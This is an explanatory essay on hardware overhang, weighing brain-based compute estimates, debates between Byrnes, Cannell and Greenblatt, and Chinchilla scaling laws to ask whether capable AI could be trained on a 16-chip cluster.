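# Hardware overhang: whether capable AI could be built on small clusters, and what that means for publishing AI research

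## What a hardware overhang is and how small a small cluster is

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is a situation in which much more computing hardware already exists than a newly found algorithm needs to produce or run powerful AI. A handful of companies now train the most capable AI models, in data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the right algorithm needs little computation, only present methods require so many chips, and thousands of university groups, start-ups and government offices could build what only those companies can build now, on machines they already own or could rent. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) associates the extreme version of this idea above all with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that version, a small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to far beyond human ability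 within days, weeks or perhaps months.

### Training, running and algorithmic efficiency

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Inference compute is the arithmetic needed to run the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in about seventeen minutes.

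Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold, and for that purpose every chip in the world now does the work of ten. Economists of AI call compute adjusted in this way effective compute. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software raises the output of both installed and future chips, while better hardware helps only those who buy the new chips. This asymmetry explains why overhangs can arise. Chips accumulate over years, and a better algorithm can then reach all of them as fast as people can copy the code.

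*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the compute that existing infrastructure supports with the compute required for a given capability, which algorithmic progress lowers. An overhang exists when the ratio of supported to required compute is large. The paper mostly uses this comparison to study the reverse problem, where software progress is held up by the supply of chips and electricity. For small clusters, the required compute should be compared with what one modest group can obtain, rather than with the world's total stock of chips.

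### What people mean by "overhang"

The term predates large language models. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, used it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk with Carl Shulman. They argued that how fast AI can grow after reaching human level depends on whether hardware or ideas were scarce. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI arrives as soon as somebody can afford a big enough machine. It uses all of that machine's capacity, so afterwards it can grow no faster than hardware does. If ideas are scarce, hardware keeps improving for years after it has become good enough, and whoever finally has the ideas can immediately run the AI in many copies or very fast.

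Sandberg leaned towards the view that a scarcity of ideas was limiting AI progress. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. This suggested that progress depended on rare insights, which come one after another and which extra researchers do little to speed up. That evidence is now dated. The language models of the 2020s came from a great increase in hardware, but they also use algorithms that nobody had in 2010, so they could support either side of Sandberg's argument.

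The original meaning concerns running AI once the software exists. Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom's *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a "computing overhang" in the same way. If the algorithms prove very hard to find, cheap computing power accumulates in the meantime, and digital minds soon outnumber humans once someone finds them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software. In the opposite situation, the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

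Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea to the question of how quickly a human-level machine would become a vastly superhuman one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the fourth chapter, he thought a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A later chapter, summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, argues that a larger overhang would make the intelligence explosion faster, leave less time to respond, and give small projects a better chance against larger ones. Bostrom considered that last effect a drawback because he expected small projects to care less about safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a similar concern, that an overhang would let more organisations afford a superintelligence, including low-budget teams.

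By the 2020s, people were using the term in different ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed that people stop using it, or at least define it whenever they did. Its author had asked friends what the term meant and got different answers. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because, given arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough. The post suggested that, if the field had to settle on one definition, an overhang should exist to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". This depends on budgets and spare chips. A company that spends $100 million on a training run and could spend $10 billion has such an overhang, but it doesn't help a university department.

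A commenter under the post defended a different meaning, which matters more for small clusters. In this sense, a hardware overhang means that we may be one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) with far less compute than the largest training runs to date. The commenter admitted that this is fuzzy, because even somebody who knew every possible AGI design could not tell how long researchers would take to find an efficient one. But this definition answers the author's complaint because it depends on how likely people are to find such a method, not on what would be possible with perfect knowledge.

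In practice, there can also be an overhang in one sense but not the other. A company that already spends all it can on training has no room to scale up quickly, but its training run may still use far more computing power than an undiscovered method would need.

### From a gaming card to a data centre

The table is based on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training and costs about $30,000. The last column assumes 90 days of work at 40% of peak speed, since no training run uses its chips at full capacity.

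| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s | Rough price of the chips | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming GPU (RTX 4090) | 8 × 10¹³ | $1,600 at launch | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 to 16 H100-class chips | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | $240,000 to $480,000 | 2.5 to 5 × 10²² |
| 2,000 H100-class chips | 2 × 10¹⁸ | $60 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Frontier data centre, at 500,000 H100 equivalents | 5 × 10²⁰ | $15 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

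These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They exclude buildings, networking and power, and prices change. The figure for the gaming card (a GPU, or graphics processor, the kind of chip also used to train AI) comes from Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which gives a 75% probability that a single PC with such a card could run a human-level AGI. A reader's comment on the post puts the card's peak somewhat higher, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only for dense matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in today's models. An algorithm that relied on other operations would achieve fewer FLOP/s on the same chip. That caution applies to every row, because the argument is about algorithms nobody has seen yet.

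A small cluster means the second row of the table, at most about 16 chips of the H100 class. A research group can buy that many, or rent them for 90 days for roughly $70,000 to $100,000 at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up or a national research programme can afford two thousand chips, but that is no longer a small cluster. The claim also excludes training spread over many sites through the internet, because it still needs a large total amount of compute.

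The data centre in the last row has about 30,000 times the computing power of 16 chips. A small group with 16 chips would need methods that much more efficient than present ones to do in 90 days what the whole data centre could do in the same time. The real gap may be a good deal smaller, because the group could wait longer and companies do not give a whole site to one training run for a full quarter. Even so, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would not come close to closing it.

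### Why one trained model becomes many

Training a model takes so much more computation than running it that hardware able to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward.

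Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Training it needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 2,000 H100s for three months. A running copy that writes 10 tokens a second needs 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 40% of peak the 2,000 chips deliver 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for about 570,000 copies. The number of parameters cancels out:

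copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

If a model and its training cluster grow in proportion and the training text stays the same, the cluster can run the same number of copies of the model. Training on more text in the same time takes a larger cluster, which can run more copies.

Limited memory reduces the number of copies that can run. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and all copies on the server can share them. Each copy also needs its own working memory, about 2.7 gigabytes for a Llama-style model with 8,000 tokens of context. A server can therefore hold about 185 copies, and 250 servers can hold about 46,000. Longer contexts reduce these numbers further. By the same calculation, 16 chips could hold about 370 copies of a model that would have taken them 31 years to train.

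With models of today's kind, the training run itself creates a surplus of computing power. Sandberg, by contrast, expected an AI that arrived as soon as the hardware allowed to leave little computing power for further copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues against building AI early to keep the overhang small, because when training ends, the hardware becomes free to run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs.

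A system that learned as people do might need much less training compute, relative to the compute needed to run it, than a language model does. Byrnes notes that estimating this ratio from brains gives a figure about seven orders of magnitude lower than extrapolating from language models, and says he has no great explanation for the gap. A person learns for decades on the same hardware that does the thinking. Compressing thirty years of such learning into 90 days would take about 120 times the hardware needed to run one copy, so the same hardware could run about 120 copies afterwards. Running many more copies than that would require other people's chips, which would be the overhang in AI Impacts' sense.

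### The argument in four premises

The claim about small clusters combines several claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A much more efficient method exists. Estimates of the brain's computation bear on this, as do measured falls in the compute that a given capability needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reckons that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, judged by the computation a brain has used by adulthood. If that is near the truth, a method as good as the brain's would more than close the factor of 30,000.
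2. Somebody can find the method without a data centre. Here the evidence is what past discoveries cost in experiments, and how far AI agents get when they do research on small machines. Byrnes finds it plausible that a start-up or university group would come first, because people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on huge ones. Such a group might then push its method to human level on the machines at hand before anyone paid for a giant run.
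3. The method works at small scale. Some innovations are compute-dependent, meaning that their advantage appears or grows only in large training runs. Controlled experiments can test for this, and systems that people have already built cheaply show what small scale allows.
4. Once known, the method spreads. The record of what happened after laboratories withheld or published their results is the place to look.

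A hardware overhang matters only if an efficient method for building AGI exists and works at small scale. If so, the consequences depend on who can find the method and whether it spreads. If a small group can find it but keeps it secret, there is one unexpected builder of AGI. If only a company with a data centre can find it, and it then gets out, the company is first and thousands of groups can follow. The company's decision about whether to publish matters most in the second case.

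A company with 500,000 chips could use the same method to build a stronger system than a small group could, and some people conclude that the small group hardly matters. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the ability to do something like engineer a pandemic depends mainly on a system's absolute capability, even if stronger systems exist elsewhere.

A reader raises a harder objection in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*. If a project approaching human-level AI used very little hardware, more would be cheap for it, so it would be surprising if the project had not already bought plenty. Another reader answered that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly does, but conceded that the sudden jump would then need explaining. The objection is strongest against a method that works a little from the start, because its inventors would have every reason to add chips well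 before it reached human level. The first AGI would then appear on a large cluster.

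## Estimates from the human brain

A person learns language, science and engineering within a few decades, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. If the brain does this with little computation, then a method exists that needs far less hardware than today's language models do. The amount of computation depends on how many operations a brain performs each second and how many seconds it spends learning, both of which have to be estimated.

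### Counting signals at the synapses

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He put most weight on the "mechanistic method", which his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) explains step by step.

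Nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The method counts these arrivals and assigns each a cost:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. In the simplest models, processing each spike takes about one operation. He allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Determining when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons also totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

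Learning changes the synapses, but Carlsmith thinks the computation this takes plausibly fits within the same budget, partly because many of the changes happen slowly. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, to add little. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, which is about the peak speed of one H100. He gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

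Carlsmith's other methods give less consistent results. One scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats these higher figures as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, since the networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires. He also warns that he is a philosopher by training, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

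Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks a new bridge would take. A good study might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it would not show the smallest number that could work. Likewise, an accurate estimate for the brain would give only an upper bound on the computation an efficient AI needs.

### From Carlsmith's range to one graphics card

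Byrnes uses the same formula in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and picks a value near the bottom of each range. He takes 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and generous rounding. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per arrival, citing a model in which groups of synapses do little more than logical ANDs and ORs. The product is 10¹³ FLOP/s, which he rounds up to 10¹⁴ to be safe. An RTX 4090 gaming card runs at about that speed.

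Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower still. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly or by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, which takes orders of magnitude more computation. Counting FLOP per synapse is like counting the operations in the simulation, so he would divide the estimate by perhaps another 100 for a program that implements the brain's learning method directly. He says he has no justification for that particular number. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. A perfectly faithful emulator of a 1990 Super Nintendo ran poorly on a 3 GHz computer, while less accurate emulators had run the same games on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s. The example makes a large reduction plausible but doesn't show how large it would be for a brain.

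Besides his 75% estimate for a 2023 gaming PC, Byrnes gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run a human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann. Both estimates allow about three years after the method becomes widely known for people to make it efficient, and the first version could need a much larger machine.

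Others put the requirement far higher. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-parity AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. Byrnes suspects that they had scaled-up language models in mind. Their question also set a lower bar than matching von Neumann's abilities. The researcher known as davidad argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

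Yudkowsky's estimates are much lower. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought humans might eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though coming close could take a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims. He doubts that the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can address could hold enough knowledge of the world, and a critic pointed out that even a few operations on every pixel of live video would exceed the chip's speed.

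Chess gives some support to the idea that the brain's count is a loose upper bound. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observed in 2018 that superhuman chess takes much less computation than an insect's brain. He thought it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would beat people at science. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, by the engineer Jacob Cannell, argues that games like chess and Go are so simple that a tiny network can predict them completely, and most of a brain is wasted on them. Science has no such simple rules. Cannell also notes that game programmers used to reach the limits of each new generation of hardware within a few years, and that even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern 3D engine running on a 1970s Atari. However, the case for small clusters doesn't need Yudkowsky's claim, since gaming cards are already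 widespread.

### Memory and sparse circuits

A chip that can do 10¹⁴ operations a second is useless without enough memory to hold the numbers it works on and enough bandwidth to fetch them. Carlsmith assumed both, so we can't determine from his figures alone which machine would be sufficient.

Byrnes estimates the brain's stored knowledge by comparing it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it holds 100 times more knowledge of words and facts than any person. A person's knowledge of words and facts would then take up about 1 gigabyte. If about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores this knowledge, the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

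Byrnes corrected this in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Well compressed, the text might take only about 3 gigabytes, but it could take much more, so Byrnes settled on an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. That would not fit in the gaming card's 24 gigabytes, but a server with eight H100s has about six times that much memory. Byrnes had already allowed for errors of this size, so he did not change his probabilities.

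Cannell objects that a count of stored information leaves out how large the circuit has to be. Each neuron in the brain connects to very few of the others, so the network is sparse, whereas graphics chips reach full speed only on dense arithmetic. A comment under Byrnes's post estimates that running the brain's network on dense hardware means updating 10¹⁵ connections, most of them zeros, 100 times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the chip must instead fetch about one byte for every operation, it needs 10¹⁴ bytes a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can deliver.

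According to Byrnes, Cannell thinks training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs, mainly for memory. Another reader, who designs AI hardware, reached nearly the same number. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, which comes to 68 terabytes. Seventeen H100s running at peak speed could do the arithmetic, but storing the connections would take about 960 data-centre GPUs, costing about $24 million. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, about a fiftieth of the 68 terabytes needed.

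Byrnes replies that the brain has to keep many copies of the same information. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it across the whole picture, while the visual cortex apparently must learn edge detection separately in hundreds of thousands of places. Synapses also perform calculations as well as storing information, so a single fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses. The hardware engineer objects that parallel processors need their own copies too.

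The more serious objection is that the brain may need its extra synapses to learn. A comment in the same thread argues that large networks learn more from each example, and that the brain's language areas learn from at least a hundred times less text than GPT-3 did. If the extra synapses make this possible, nobody can compress them away until learning is finished. Byrnes partly accepted this argument in 2024. He now thinks spare capacity lets the brain track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guesses that this tracking accounts for less than 1% of the brain's signals, and expects researchers to find ways around any memory limit. But a small group has to train its system before compressing it, so the objection is stronger against building AGI on 16 chips than against running a finished system on a gaming PC.

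### What a lifetime of learning costs

Raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain then performs in one year of work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who estimated the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million", probably by extrapolating from language models. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section took about 140,000 times as much computation as one copy uses in a year of writing ten tokens a second.

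Carl Shulman has suggested that the human ratio is low only because people die. By the rules for language models, a network the size of the brain should train for millions of years. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts it explains most of the gap, because people's skills level off within a lifetime and the brain's learning method probably follows different rules.

If a machine could learn as a person does, its training compute would be the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the length of a childhood and education, taken here as thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The table is again based on chips running at 40% of peak speed and rented at $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

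| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Time on 16 H100-class chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10²¹ | 2 days | $1,400 to $2,100 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 6 months | $140,000 to $210,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 18 months | $420,000 to $630,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 years | $1.4 to $2.1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 500 years | $140 to $210 million |

The middle row comes from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who estimated the price at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The lower price would require renting chips at about $1 per hour each, or faster arithmetic at lower precision. At either price, a university group with a good grant could afford it. At the top of Carlsmith's range, only a large company or a government could afford it.

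Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs, after allowing for sparse circuits and slow memory. That is 20 to 2,000 times what 16 chips can do in 90 days, but well below what a frontier data centre can do in the same time. Even on his figures, a company that discovered how the brain learns would have more than enough computing power, while a small group would have too little. Cannell stresses that GPT-4 had already used about 10²⁵ FLOP, so he sees no sign that the brain's way of learning needs dramatically less computation than the present one.

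Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough even for training from scratch, though it might take many months. This doesn't follow from the figure of 10¹⁴, because a card that only matches the brain's speed would need decades to get through thirty years of learning. Training in about a year requires the additional hundredfold saving, for which he gave no justification. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks instead, which works out at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the 10²³ in the table. He also assumes that many copies can learn in parallel and pool what they learn.

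All of these numbers leave out evolution. Newborn brains already have structure from hundreds of millions of years of selection, and a commenter asked why the estimate should count only one lifetime when evolution had so much more data. The reader who had estimated lifetime compute gave some weight to both, but less to evolution because evolution is such an inefficient search. Byrnes doubts that the inherited structure is very complicated, since it has to fit in a small genome, and he thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error.

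Evolution was mostly a search for a design, and somebody who has the design doesn't need to repeat the search. Training an AGI could therefore take as little compute as the table suggests, even if finding the method took an enormous number of experiments, which might still need a data centre.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes defends the scenario in its subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement". He believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, which he regards as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, running a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

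Byrnes expects the new method to reach human level with about a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. Existing architectures differ in how much they gain from compute, so he sees no reason to expect today's scaling curves to hold for a new one. Sixteen H100s could supply that much compute in five weeks. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train a superintelligence.

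Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to get from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the systems learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. By the time it matched people, most of the hard work would be done, and more training would take it past them.

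Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in the comments. He expects an inefficient version of any new method to come first, perhaps needing 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime. Companies would run it on large clusters and combine it with imitation of human text. Somebody would have automated much of AI research on a far bigger machine more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He adds that going from skilled-human to strongly superhuman play in Go took roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. If the same held for general intelligence, a group that reached skilled-human level with 16 chips would need 480 to 4,800 chips to reach strongly superhuman level in the same time.

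Byrnes answers that imitation would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a baffling remark, where a person would ask what it means. He also asks what bottleneck could hold the new method at a middling level through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is efficiency itself, which takes time to improve. Another commenter points out that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's design probably consists of many parts that were each useful on their own, and researchers might find them one at a time. A reader replies that the steam engine also developed gradually, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in.

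One commenter gives about a 3% chance to the extreme version, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100 equivalents takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's own scenario is broader, since it allows up to two years.

### Why nobody has found it yet

A more general objection, best known from Christiano, is that somebody would have found a far more powerful method by now if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly years after they became possible, but he cites wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat as exceptions. The Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, may also turn out to have a short proof, even though it has long carried a million-dollar prize. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for years. But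 no industry was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them, so they answer Christiano only in part.

Cannell applies the same objection to evolution, which tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in separate lineages. He argues that AI researchers have since rediscovered those solutions, so a design several orders of magnitude better probably doesn't exist. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim about a home computer, but it doesn't rule out a method about as good as the brain's, which by Byrnes's estimate would already make a small cluster sufficient.

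Byrnes argues that the cortex shows AI researchers still have something to discover, but some readers think they have already discovered it. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning researchers have worked out much of how the cortex works. The same reader noted that several newer architectures match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that language models mainly lack counterparts to the brain structures around it. If so, AGI would come from adding to a language model, and the companies with the largest models would have a head start.

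Studies that find similar activity in language models and in the brain's language areas support this view, but they can't settle whether there is an efficiency gain left to find. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes imagines scientists who have invented only the plainest kind of neural network and compare it with a visual cortex that works like a convolutional network, a more efficient kind. They would find similar features in similar layers and conclude that they had understood the cortex, while missing what makes it learn quickly. Even a commenter who thinks that language models and the language areas compute mostly the same thing estimates that the language areas train on 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP, 30 to 300 times less than the 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, although the brain's operations are of the sparse kind that GPUs handle badly.

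The brain's existence proves that a physical system can learn this much from one lifetime of experience, but we can't infer from this when people will understand how. Carlsmith warns that even if his best guesses are right, they don't imply that AI as capable as the brain is coming soon, because the software may be very hard to create. A sceptic commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* made the same point about neuroscience, an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. The reader who had estimated lifetime compute replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on that scale. This reader would still give AGI about a 20% chance within a decade if progress with language models stalled. Byrnes said "probably 5 to 25 years" in 2025, but admitted that nobody knows.

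In February 2026 he published *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, partly to examine Greenblatt's claim that efficiency improves slowly, and afterwards wrote that he still stood by the 2025 post. He explained why in a note added to that post in July 2026. To the extent that language models did improve through a long series of small gains, he thinks this happened because they depend on data and compute in a way that a brain-like system would not.

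## The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

The brain suggests that an efficient method exists, but so far in AI, those with the most computing power seem to have had the advantage. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), made the best-known argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computation end up far more effective than methods built on human insight. A year later, researchers began to quantify the gains with scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more parameters, data and compute.

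### What Sutton's essay claims

Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their computers will never improve, and in that case the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake the rest.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. According to the essay, this dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat programs full of expert knowledge. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s,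 and later to deep learning. Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, whereas modern networks learn their own features and have little built in beyond convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image.

Sutton also concludes that researchers should build into programs only the methods for discovering things like space and objects, and stop building in their own ideas about them.

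None of this establishes the minimum computation a given capability needs. Sutton compares methods as computing power grows, and the method that wins can still need very little computation. The learning algorithm that Byrnes expects to find in the cortex would be the kind of general method Sutton recommends. In chess, search beat the world champion in 1997 on a special-purpose supercomputer. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that hardware and algorithms have since improved so much that any budget smartphone can beat a world champion.

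The essay gives less reason to hope that a small group would find such a method. Researchers with small machines are under constant pressure to add human knowledge, because it gives quick results at that scale. Many of the tricks that look best on 16 chips may therefore become useless with more computation.

Sutton doubts that language models bear out the lesson, though people often cite them as its greatest success. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but pointed out that they also take in a huge amount of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses. If he is right, we can't use the scaling curves of language models to estimate how much compute their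 replacement will need.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.06 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in eight. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on too little text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how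 quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded an exponent too coarsely. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

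Hoffmann's team used their results to work out how to divide training compute between model size and training text. Earlier advice was to put most extra compute into larger models. They found that parameters and training text should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. By the corrected formula, Gopher's developers could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Smaller experiments could therefore reveal that even laboratories with very large budgets had been wasting compute.

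### A constant saving and a steeper slope

With 20 tokens per parameter and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the formula gives the loss for any amount of training compute. Sixteen H100s can do 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a 20-billion-parameter model to a loss of 2.06, or 0.243 above E. The frontier data centre from the first section could do 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time and reach a loss of 1.86, or 0.038 above E. It would use 32,000 times as much compute to reduce the part of the loss above E by a factor of about six.

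A method that needs a tenth of the compute at every scale would shift the whole curve of loss against compute sideways by a constant factor. Another method might change the slope instead. Under the present formula, the loss above E falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.178, where C is the training compute. The slope-changing method in the table increases the size of this exponent by a fifth, to 0.214, but is no better than the present method at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

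| Training compute | Present loss above E | With the tenfold saving | With the steeper slope | Compute saved by the steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP (under 3 minutes on 16 chips) | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.67 | none |
| 5 × 10²² FLOP (90 days on 16 chips) | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 9-fold |
| 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP (90 days in the data centre) | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 69-fold |

A small group could discover the tenfold saving in an afternoon and benefit from it as much as anyone else. The steeper slope would look like a failure in a single short run. A group that tested several sizes would have a better chance of noticing it, because it already gives a fourfold saving at 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 chips can perform in less than two days. But the data centre would gain the most from it, so a steeper slope is an example of a compute-dependent innovation.

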